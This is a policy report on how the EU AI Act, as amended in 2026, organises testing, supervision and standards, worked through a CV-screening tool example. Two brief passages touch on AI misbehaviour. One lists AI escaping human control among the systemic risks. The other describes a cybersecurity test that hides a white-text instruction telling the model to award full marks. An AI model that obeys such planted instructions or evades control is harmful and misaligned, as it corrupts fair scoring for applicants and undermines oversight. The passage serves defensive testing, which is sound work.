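# Joint testing and AI safety standards in the European Union: what a coordinated evaluation regime would require

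## What the EU tests and under which rules

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence through one general law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. It binds every company that sells AI in the EU, including companies based elsewhere. In July 2026 the EU's legislators amended it with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

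Much of the AI Act depends on testing, such as checking whether the software in a medical device misreads scans or whether a language model can help an intruder break into a power grid. Developers do most of this testing themselves. Private assessment bodies, the authorities of the 27 member states and the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, do the rest. How far they could test together depends on what the law requires each of them to test.

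### AI systems and general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. According to the European Commission's published answers to questions about the Act, it becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, a chatbot that people open in a browser is a system built on a language model. Often different companies make the model and the system, and each then has its own duties.

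Which rules apply to a system depends on its use. The Act prohibits some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, software that infers employees' emotions at work. Since 2 December 2026 the prohibitions also cover systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If the maker did not intend that use, the ban applies when such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. An authority can hardly establish that the outcome is reproducible without testing the system.

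High-risk systems are legal, but they must meet requirements for matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The European Union's amending regulation lists the dangers that prompted these requirements, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack. Some high-risk systems belong to products, such as medical devices or lifts, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I to the Act already regulate. Others have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Lawyers often call the Annex III systems "stand-alone" because they don't have to be part of a regulated product.

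Chatbots and deepfake generators are mostly subject only to transparency duties, and all remaining systems are subject to none. An estimate made while the Commission was preparing its proposal put that last group at 85% of all AI systems, but it predates the spread of large language models into ordinary office software.

On the model track, obligations depend more on a model's capabilities than on its use. Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that stem from these models' high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale, with effects on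 public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can enter this group by matching or exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for example after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) warned in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* that the threshold was quickly becoming outdated because smaller models were becoming more capable.

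*Article 55*, as reproduced on the RGPD website, requires providers of these models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Most of the providers concerned have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that spells out how to do this. The AI Office may also evaluate a model itself. *Article 92*, in the official text on the European Commission's website, allows the Commission to request access to the model through a software interface or to its source code, either when the provider's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. No authority has to approve a model before its release.

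| What the rules cover | Who tests | When | Against what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | No routine test; an authority may investigate | On suspicion | The bans in Article 5 |
| High-risk systems, Annex III uses | The provider; for some biometric systems, an outside body | Before sale, from 2 December 2027 | The Act's high-risk requirements |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | The manufacturer or an outside body, depending on the product law | Before sale, from 2 August 2028 | The high-risk requirements together with the product law |
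| Other systems | Nobody has to | No fixed point | Transparency duties for some |
| All general-purpose models | The provider documents the model | Since 2 August 2025 | Documentation and copyright duties |
| Models with systemic risk | The provider; the AI Office may evaluate too | Provider since 2 August 2025, AI Office since 2 August 2026 | State-of-the-art protocols, in practice the Code of Practice |

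### A CV-screening tool on both tracks

Suppose a small company sells recruitment software that scores each applicant's CV against a job description and shows the recruiter the best five. The software sends every CV to a large language model that belongs to a much bigger developer, and the company has not trained a model of its own.

People in the field use "testing", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, and the Act has no general definition of these terms. A test is a procedure that yields a result. For example, the company could copy 2,000 CVs, changing only the first name from a man's to a woman's, and count how often the score changes. An evaluation draws on several tests and other evidence to reach a wider judgement, such as whether the tool is accurate and fair enough for hiring, or whether the language model could give real help to a cyberattacker. In an audit, someone examines the organisation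 and its records. An auditor would check whether the company ran the name-swapping test, and whether it did so on the version it now sells.

The amended AI Act, as marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements. Tests and audits can feed into this legal determination. A standard is a written specification of how to carry out tests, audits or assessments, such as how many CVs to use, which groups of applicants to compare, and perhaps how large a difference between them is too large. A standard is harmonised if the Commission requested it and the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. If a company follows a harmonised standard, its product is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

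The big developer's model falls under separate rules. If it carries systemic risk, the developer has to evaluate it and reduce the risks it finds. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, gives the Commission's examples of such risks. They include cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, AI that escapes human control, incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear material, and dangers to fundamental rights. Discrimination could come up under the last of these, but a model can go through this whole process without anyone testing it on CVs and a job description.

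That task falls to the small company, on the system track. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classifies a tool that scores and ranks job applicants as high-risk. This holds even if the recruiter can overrule the ranking, because the scores remain a primary input to the decision. A tool that only arranges the contents of CVs in a searchable database is not high-risk, because it performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that helps applicants improve their own CVs falls outside the recruitment category.

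The company must therefore carry out a conformity assessment, and the European Commission's *Article 43* assigns the job to the company itself. The procedure bears the name "internal control" and has only a few steps, all of them in RGPD's *Annex VI*, another online copy of the law:

- The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act.
- It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements.
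- It verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

A provider that is satisfied with its own assessment may sell the system. This procedure, called internal control, covers seven of the eight areas in Annex III. The Act can require a notified body, an assessment organisation that a member state has designated, only in the remaining area, biometric systems such as remote face recognition. Even there, a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards can choose internal control. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires a notified body to examine the quality management system and the technical documentation, and to keep the provider under surveillance afterwards.

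Most stand-alone high-risk systems therefore reach the market on their provider's own assessment. When officials or companies refer to "EU testing" of such systems, they often mean a procedure in which nobody outside the company tests the system before sale. The Commission may extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas without a new law, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

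The company in the example also cannot see inside the model it relies on. The July amendments partly address this by requiring the company and the model's developer to specify, in a written agreement, the information and technical access the company needs to comply. Breaches of this duty are punishable by fines. If the company believes the developer has broken its own obligations as a model provider, it can also complain through a European Commission channel for businesses in this position.

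Models also change often. If the developer releases a new version and the company switches to it, the old assessment may no longer hold. The Act requires a new one after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan and assess at the start and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Novelli and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) should not count unless it involves, for example, particularly biased data or the removal of safety layers. That is a reasonable reading, but only a fresh test would show whether the new version of a CV tool treats applicants differently.

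### The calendar after the Digital Omnibus

The obligations in the model track have applied since 2 August 2025, although models on the market before that day have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can demand information, request access to a model for evaluation, require measures against risks, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission describes technical talks with providers as its first tool and keeps these powers for cases in which talks are not enough.

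The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. As of December 2026, the company in the example can sell its CV tool without any conformity assessment under the AI Act, though it must already comply with the Act's prohibitions and with other EU law, such as data protection law.

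The legislators gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment arrangements meant to supervise them. They wrote in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the amending regulation, that this had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The European Commission had made much the same case when it proposed the change in 2025, but its proposal tied the starting date to the readiness of standards and other support, with a final deadline 16 months after the original date for Annex III and 12 months after it for products. Parliament and Council dropped the condition and made those final deadlines the fixed starting dates. The high-risk rules will now start on schedule even if the standards are late again, in which case providers would have to assess their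 compliance directly against the general wording of the law.

The rules are more lenient for older systems. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without assessment until it significantly changes the design. A CV tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, while an identical tool first sold two months later would have to comply immediately. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030. Many of the high-risk products in use in 2028 may therefore have no conformity assessment for EU-wide testers to check.

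### What a coordinated evaluation regime would be

Novelli and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the Act's success depends on "a uniform, coordinated, and well-funded governance setting". The CV tool can illustrate what coordination means for testing.

If an authority in Portugal swaps the names on a set of CVs and finds that the tool marks women down, while the company's own test found no difference, the two results contradict each other only if both tests measured the same thing. A coordinated regime therefore needs common methods, which here means comparable CVs, the same version of the tool and an agreed way of calculating the difference. It also needs to let small authorities use laboratories elsewhere, because few of the 27 countries will have the specialists and computing power to test every kind of AI. The Portuguese result would have to be valid across the EU, so that Finland, for example,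 could rely on it without repeating the test. Everyone involved would also need to know in advance who decides what happens next. In this case the decision would normally start with a national authority, because the tool and the model come from separate developers. If one company or corporate group had made both, the AI Office would decide.

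## Who has the power to test: Brussels and the national authorities

Whether Brussels or a national authority may test an AI system depends mainly on who made the model inside it. Under Article 75(1) of the AI Act, which EU legislators rewrote in July 2026, the AI Office in Brussels alone supervises a system if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. Two companies count as one if they belong to the same "undertaking", roughly a corporate group that acts as a single business. If the language-model developer in the earlier example bought the small company behind the CV tool, supervision of the tool would pass to the AI Office, even if the tool's code stayed the same.

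The AI Office also has exclusive power over any AI system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe as long in the making. The AI Office already had power over ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models, so ChatGPT now qualifies on both grounds. According to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026), Reddit and Roblox also face additional DSA obligations, and AI features on those services would likewise fall under the AI Office.

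Some systems stay with national authorities even when one company made both the system and the model:

- systems related to Annex I products, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply;
- systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide, insofar as they fall under Article 74(6);
- systems for the administration of justice.

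The wording of this list leaves some doubts. Article 74(6) covers banks and other financial institutions, whose AI systems remain with their usual financial supervisors. Police and border systems come under Article 74(8) instead, so the scope of their exception is debatable. The amending regulation also applies the exceptions only to the rule about common developers. Read literally, it would keep a research tool for judges under national supervision if the tool's maker sold it separately, but would move it to the AI Office if the maker built it into ChatGPT.

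The AI Office has exclusive power over the companies that provide these systems. This power covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems, only if they belong to the same undertaking as the provider. An employer that uses somebody else's chatbot to sort applicants therefore answers to a national authority for its own conduct. The European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for systems that the EU's own institutions use. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that this division of responsibility has applied to the prohibitions and the transparency rules since 2 August 2026.

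### From a first request to a fine

New Articles 75a to 75d set out the AI Office's powers over the systems it supervises. It has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority and a few more. Separate articles govern its powers over models. Where the Act requires an outside assessment before a system is sold, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment but must entrust the work to notified bodies.

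The AI Office can start an inquiry on its own initiative or in response to a complaint, and it has opened an online tool for complaints. To open a formal investigation, it needs reasonable grounds to suspect that a company has broken the Act, and it must notify the company. It may use its powers before then, so it can look into a chatbot without first accusing anyone.

The mildest of these powers is a simple request for information. The company may decline to answer, but it risks a fine if it answers incorrectly. The AI Office can also demand the information by formal decision. The company then risks a fine for an incomplete answer too, but it may challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Either kind of request can cover technical documentation, data sets and, under conditions, source code. The national authority in the country where the company or its legal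 representative is based receives a copy of the request.

The most useful power for testing is probably in Article 75a(6), which lets the AI Office order a company "to provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". Testers need a working system to find out how it treats 2,000 altered CVs, or whether its safeguards against intimate images hold when users try to get round them. The AI Office can also order the company to keep all relevant data and documents.

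Inspections may be remote or on site. Officials may enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a court's permission, the judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file. The right of entry covers only premises in the EU. Several of the largest model developers have their headquarters in the United States, so an order to provide access to their systems will often be more useful than inspecting a European sales office.

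The AI Office does not have to do all this with its own staff. It may ask a national authority to inspect a company in that authority's territory on its behalf, under national law. It may also appoint independent experts and auditors, and borrow experts, auditors and investigative teams from national authorities if those authorities agree. It must share what these people find with the relevant national authorities. For example, a team of Dutch and Finnish specialists could test a chatbot under the AI Office's direction without any change in the law. But each authority can refuse to lend its staff, and many have few to spare.

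A company under investigation can offer commitments, such as adding a safeguard by a certain date. If the AI Office accepts them, it can make them binding and close the case, then reopen it if the company breaks them, the facts change materially or the company supplied misleading information. Otherwise the Office sends the company its preliminary findings, gives it access to the file within limits that protect business secrets, and may then adopt a non-compliance decision with fines. It can fine the company for breaching any provision that applies to it. To enforce an order, including one to submit to an inspection, it can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay. It must publish its decisions on commitments and non-compliance, including the names of the parties.

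### When a national authority wants Brussels to act

National authorities will often hear of a problem first, because people complain in their own language to an office they know. If the AI Office supervises the system, the national authority cannot open its own case against the provider under the AI Act, but Article 75(2a) allows it to ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The request must name the company, describe the facts, identify the provisions in question and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion, including any harm. Article 75a also mentions such requests but requires only a "reason to suspect", and nothing in the regulation explains the difference.

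The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the national authority's request and reply within four months, stating either that it intends to use its powers or why it will not. If it goes ahead, it must keep the authority informed of major developments, but the investigation itself has no deadline. Article 75 does not provide an appeal for an authority that disagrees with a refusal.

This arrangement protects companies from 27 parallel investigations of the same chatbot, but a national authority with good evidence may have to wait four months to learn whether anyone will run a test. It could shorten the wait by sending test results with its request, since these would be the best evidence for its suspicion. It would have to obtain them as an ordinary user of the chatbot, because it cannot order the provider to cooperate.

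### What a national authority can demand

Market surveillance authorities hold this power for all other systems. Such authorities have long enforced EU product law on toys, lifts and electrical goods, and the AI Act builds on their existing powers. *Market surveillance*, a page by the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the routine work. The authority checks samples of AI products and documents such as declarations of conformity, and it follows up complaints.

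Article 74 also lets the authorities monitor systems remotely and obtain providers' documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. They can obtain source code only for high-risk systems, and only if they need it to assess whether the system conforms to the Act and the data and documentation have proved insufficient.

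In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS considers even this excessive in most cases, because the code may be enormous, change continuously and be too difficult for most authorities to interpret. When a tool is built on a language model, its code also doesn't explain the model's output. The CV tool's code would show the instructions it sends to the model with each CV, but not why the model gives a lower score to a woman's name. An authority would learn more by running the tool on many pairs of CVs. But the Act gives national authorities no express power, like the one in Article 75a(6), to order access to a working system, so they have to rely on samples and on their general powers under product law.

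Under Article 75(3), which the July amendments left unchanged, a national authority can ask the AI Office for help if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model. The Office can enforce access to that information and must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

Equality bodies, data protection authorities and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights have a more indirect route to testing. They can request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. If the documents do not settle the matter, Article 77 allows these bodies to ask the authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system. An equality body that suspects the CV tool of discrimination could therefore prompt a test, although it has no power to carry one out itself.

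Article 74 also allows national authorities to carry out joint activities, including joint investigations, on categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more member states. They can do so among themselves or with the Commission, and the AI Office supports the coordination. This is the Act's clearest basis for testing across borders. However, participation is voluntary, and because the provision covers only high-risk systems, authorities will have little to investigate under it before December 2027.

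### 27 national arrangements

All of this assumes that member states have designated their authorities, which they had to do by 2 August 2025. Most missed the deadline. Each country also needs a single point of contact, the office that represents its authorities to Brussels and the other states. In April 2026 the European Commission's official list named one for only eight of the 27 countries, and three of those entries still awaited a final national decision. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) had also counted eight in March.

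The list probably makes the situation look worse than it was. Its entries for Denmark and Finland were blank, although Denmark's law had been in force since August 2025 and Finland's since January 2026. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine states that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors notified bodies. Another twelve had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had designated nobody. Some of the pending bills may have become law since then.

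CMS counts around 2,000 authorities by including the offices that supervise other regulated products, from cosmetics to fireworks. One of its examples is the Greek recycling agency. The figure shows how many offices could have a role once AI is in all those products. CMS's statement that every member state has notified its AI authorities conflicts with the Commission's list.

| Member state | Arrangement | Status in June 2026 |
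|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | One authority, the communications commissioner, for all roles | Designated |
| Lithuania | Telecoms regulator | Designated |
| Italy | Cybersecurity agency | Law in force |
| Hungary | Minister for Enterprise Development | Decree adopted |
| Denmark | Digital government agency, with the data protection authority and the courts' administration | Law in force |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies | Designated |
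| Luxembourg | Data protection commission as main authority | Draft law |
| Germany | Federal network regulator (Bundesnetzagentur) | Bill not yet through parliament |
| Netherlands | Ten sector authorities, two of them coordinating | Draft law |
| Poland | A new commission for AI | Adopted by the lower house |
| Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece | No authority yet | Not designated |

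Before the states made these choices, Novelli and colleagues compared a new agency, an existing one, and a centre of AI experts inside an existing authority. They warned that a new agency would take time to build and might lack experience of particular industries, while an existing one might consider AI only as it affects its own sector. For Germany, they favoured the expert centre because it would combine knowledge of AI with knowledge of a sector. They expected governments to prefer existing agencies for convenience, and most have chosen them. Poland chose a new body, and Spain had already created one in 2023.

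A telecoms regulator, a data protection commission and a cybersecurity agency would each test the CV tool differently. The data protection commission might begin with the applicants' personal data, and the cybersecurity agency with the tool's resistance to attack. Either may lack experience in measuring discrimination in hiring. In Ireland or the Netherlands, a company may also have to find out which of ten or more bodies is responsible for its product.

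A national authority has to send its request to the AI Office through its country's single point of contact, so a country that has not designated one also lacks the prescribed channel. The Commission can start infringement proceedings against a state that has designated no authority.

### The AI Board as coordinator

The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, is responsible for coordinating these authorities and promoting consistent enforcement. One of its subgroups serves as the "administrative cooperation group" for AI, the type of forum in which the EU's product authorities normally coordinate their work. The Board has no inspectors of its own and cannot order a company to open its system to testers.

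The European Commission lists ten Board meetings between September 2024 and November 2026, four of them in 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that at the most recent one, on 18 November, member states compared their experience with market surveillance and prohibited practices. Ireland chaired that meeting because it held the rotating Council presidency. The Board then endorsed new rules that will give it an elected chair with a two-year term. That should make it easier to complete a joint testing project, since a Council presidency lasts only six months.

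### One model, two supervisors

Suppose it is 2028 and the high-risk rules for recruitment apply. A large developer sells a chatbot with a function for ranking job applicants. The small company from the earlier example sells its CV tool, which runs on the same language model as the chatbot. Applicants in Lithuania complain that both products mark women down.

The AI Office has authority over the chatbot because one company made both the chatbot and the model. The Lithuanian telecoms regulator can send the AI Office a request and should have an answer within four months. If the AI Office takes the case, it can order access to the ranking function and run the name-swapping test, perhaps with Lithuanian experts. The regulator keeps its power over Lithuanian employers that use the chatbot, so it could examine whether they follow the instructions and supervise the rankings properly.

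If the chatbot is also a designated search engine, as ChatGPT is, a different Commission team supervises it under the DSA. Under the recitals of the amending regulation, assessment of such a system starts with the DSA's risk assessments and audits. The recitals also allow officials to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Without the company's consent, however, a test result from one team may be of little use to the other.

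National authorities remain responsible for the CV tool. The Lithuanian regulator can take up the complaint at once, demand documents and data sets from the small company, and test the tool. Authorities in other countries where the company sells the tool can do the same. If the problem seems to come from the language model, the regulator can ask the AI Office for information about the model, and the AI Office may decide to examine it under its separate powers.

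The two inquiries could reach different conclusions for good reasons. The developer may have added a correction to its own ranking function that the small company's tool lacks, or the small company's instructions to the model may make the bias worse. But the conclusions could also differ merely because the two bodies tested in different ways. Articles 74 and 75 require the bodies to cooperate, but set no common test and no limit on the gap between men's and women's scores.

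## How legal requirements become standards and pass marks

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". The company behind the CV tool cannot test its product against that phrase, which includes no required score, test data or definition of what is appropriate for ranking job applicants. EU legislators left these details out on purpose. Since 1985 they have generally written only "essential requirements" into product laws and relied on European standards for the rest, as the European Commission explained in its February 2026 reply to an inquiry into AI standards.

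### From a request to a legal effect

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the AI Act. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, the committee adopts suitable international standards and writes its own to support EU law.

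The Commission starts the process with a formal request. It sent its first request for AI standards in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025. Experts from the national bodies then draft the text. Seven Commission officials, five of them from the AI Office, follow the work as observers but neither draft nor vote. Anyone may comment on a finished draft in a public enquiry, and the national bodies then normally vote on the final version. The Commission checks the result against the Act and its own request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity takes effect only after that citation.

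EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard to complete this route for the AI Act. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft, went out for enquiry in October 2025, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) set a German comment deadline of 20 April 2026. The approval vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication on 30 July. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that the standard took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it.

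If the CV company follows EN 18286, authorities will presume that it has a proper quality management system, but not that its tool is accurate. The company may instead demonstrate compliance in another way. An authority with contrary test results can still challenge a company that followed every clause, because a presumption is not proof.

The Commission reviews each standard against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard has to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests have to be reproducible, so that anyone can verify compliance objectively. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. An accuracy standard that met all these criteria would come close to setting a pass mark. After citation, member states and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission may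 then restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Where each standard stands

JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July 2026 and was working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's national quality portal. The table combines the data sheet's list with later news about EN 18286. "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Document | Status |
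|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Quality and governance of data | prEN 18284 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Drafts in July 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Draft in July 2026 |
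| Robustness | No separate draft listed | International standards exist for neural networks |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft in July 2026; a technical report dates from 2024 |

The gap for robustness may be smaller than it looks, because the sheet names only about half of the 35 projects and another draft may cover the subject under a different title. Even so, in mid-2026 there was no obvious document to consult on how the EU would measure robustness.

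The work has been late for years. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional package of measures adopted in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to let a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the key standards available in the last quarter of 2026. A draft may also skip the final vote if it passes the enquiry vote, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. CMS reported that several committee members warned the shortcuts could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

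Even a standard that meets the new target will not have legal effect immediately. EN 18286 was cited about three months after its adoption in July. At that pace, a standard adopted at the end of December 2026 would gain its presumption of conformity around April 2027, eight months before the rules for recruitment tools apply. The company would have those eight months to buy the text, change its procedures and test its tool.

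Several things slowed the committee. It began drafting before the Act was final. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the standards' technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The committee also could not just adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation. The Commission had rejected that standard as a basis for the Act's quality management duty because it defines "risk" differently and has a different aim. In ISO's management standards, risk generally means uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act addresses harm to other people, so a recruitment firm could manage its commercial risks well and still treat applicants unfairly.

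### Procedures and scores

EN 18286 is a process standard, meaning it covers how a company organises and documents its work. Article 17 of the Act requires the quality management system to include written procedures for testing an AI system before, during and after development. An assessor can check whether the CV company has and follows these procedures. A performance standard would instead set a result the tool must reach, such as a minimum share of suitable applicants among the five it recommends.

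Judging by their titles, most of the other drafts are also mainly about process. They cover risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and data governance. The draft on computer vision concerns evaluation methods, so it may explain how to measure accuracy without setting a minimum. A common method would help a coordinated regime because two laboratories could compare their figures, though they could still disagree on whether a figure was good enough.

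This emphasis comes partly from the Act itself. Many of its requirements are for a process, such as a risk management system, so a standard that translates them will describe a process too. It also comes from the range of products covered, since EN 18286 and most of the drafts apply to every sector. An error rate that is tolerable in software that sorts CVs could be disastrous in software that looks for tumours, so a standard for both can hardly set a single maximum.

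Standards bodies also work by consensus. Companies can agree fairly easily that everyone should record test results, but a company has reason to oppose a minimum score that its product would miss. The measurement methods for many tasks are also unsettled. In July 2026 the international committee on AI was still working on its standards for testing AI, for evaluating language systems, and for measuring performance in classification and recommendation. The last is probably the closest to what the CV tool does.

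Process standards do not become obsolete whenever a new model appears, and they can make a company look for problems that no fixed test would reveal. If the Portuguese authority and the company get different results from the CV tool, though, good records will help them find out why but will not establish whether the tool is acceptable.

### A pass mark for the CV tool

If a standard translated "appropriate level of accuracy" into a test for the CV tool, it might require testing the tool on 1,600 past vacancies with 50 applicants each (all numbers here are invented for illustration). To pass, the tool's top five would have to include the applicant whom a panel of recruiters ranked first in at least 85% of cases, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval would also have to be at least 85%.

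The metric here is the share of vacancies in which the panel's favourite reaches the tool's top five. Another possible metric is how closely the tool's whole ranking matches the panel's. A tool can do well on one and badly on the other, so a company that may choose its own metric will be tempted to pick the one on which its tool scores better. An overall average can also hide discrimination. If half of the panel's favourites are women, a tool that puts 93% of the favoured men and 83% of the favoured women in its top five still scores 88%.

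The standard would have to specify the test data, including the occupations, languages and mix of applicants. Lithuanian CVs for nursing jobs may produce different results from English CVs for sales jobs. The data would also have to be kept secret from developers. If the CVs and the panel's rankings became public, a later language model could learn them in training, and its score would no longer measure how it treats unfamiliar applicants.

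Testers would need to record the versions of the tool and the language model, the instructions the tool sends to the model, and the settings. They would also need to run the test several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which the phrasing of questions alone changed results substantially, and a study in which ten runs of the same science test gave noisy results.

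The 85% threshold is the most contestable part, because how many good applicants a tool should be allowed to overlook depends on how much weight people give to a missed job compared with the time recruiters save. Experts could measure how often recruiters agree with each other, or how well existing tools perform, but they could not set the threshold from those figures alone.

Finally, the standard has to specify how much uncertainty is allowed. Suppose the tool finds the favourite in 88% of cases. With 400 vacancies, the standard error is the square root of 0.88 × 0.12 / 400, or about 1.6 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 84.8% to 91.2%. The tool passes if only the measured score counts, but fails if the lower end of the interval must reach 85%. With 1,600 vacancies and the same score, the interval runs from 86.4% to 89.6%, and the tool passes under both rules.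 Two authorities applying the stricter rule could therefore both measure 88% for the same tool and reach opposite verdicts because one used fewer vacancies.

All this covers only accuracy. A robustness test might check whether the score changes when an applicant saves the same CV in a different format. For cybersecurity, testers might hide an instruction in white text that tells the language model to give the applicant full marks. A tool that agrees with the panel may reproduce the panel's mistakes, so a good score would not show that the recommended applicants do well in the job.

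Article 15(2) requires the Commission to work with measurement and benchmarking bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Shared benchmarks could supply some of what is missing, namely the metric, the data and the conditions. However, the provision sets no deadline or minimum scores and obliges nobody to use the results. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate their system is and which metrics they used. Without a common method, a recruiter who compares two CV tools may find two figures that measure different things.

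### Common specifications and other fallbacks

Article 41 allows the Commission to write technical rules itself, called common specifications, which create the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The Commission can do this only if it has asked for a standard and one of four things has happened: no standards body accepted the request, the standard missed its deadline, it did not comply with the request, or it did not adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission cannot use this power if the Official Journal already cites a standard that covers the requirement, or is likely to cite one within a reasonable period.

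A provider that does not follow a common specification has to justify its choice and show that its own solution is at least equivalent. It has to explain more than a provider that does not follow a harmonised standard. Common specifications are a stopgap, because the Commission has to repeal any rules in them that overlap with a harmonised standard once the EU cites that standard.

In February 2026 the European Commission wrote that it was not planning common specifications, because it valued the consensus and technical knowledge in the standards process. It said it might instead publish guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance is quicker to produce but gives companies no presumption of conformity. Waiting for the finished standards is also risky, because a rejection in the summer of 2027 would leave only a few months to write,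 consult on and adopt a replacement before December. The legislators wrote in July 2026 that the Commission should have support measures ready "in due time", and listed common specifications among the useful instruments, along with guidance, standards and codes of practice.

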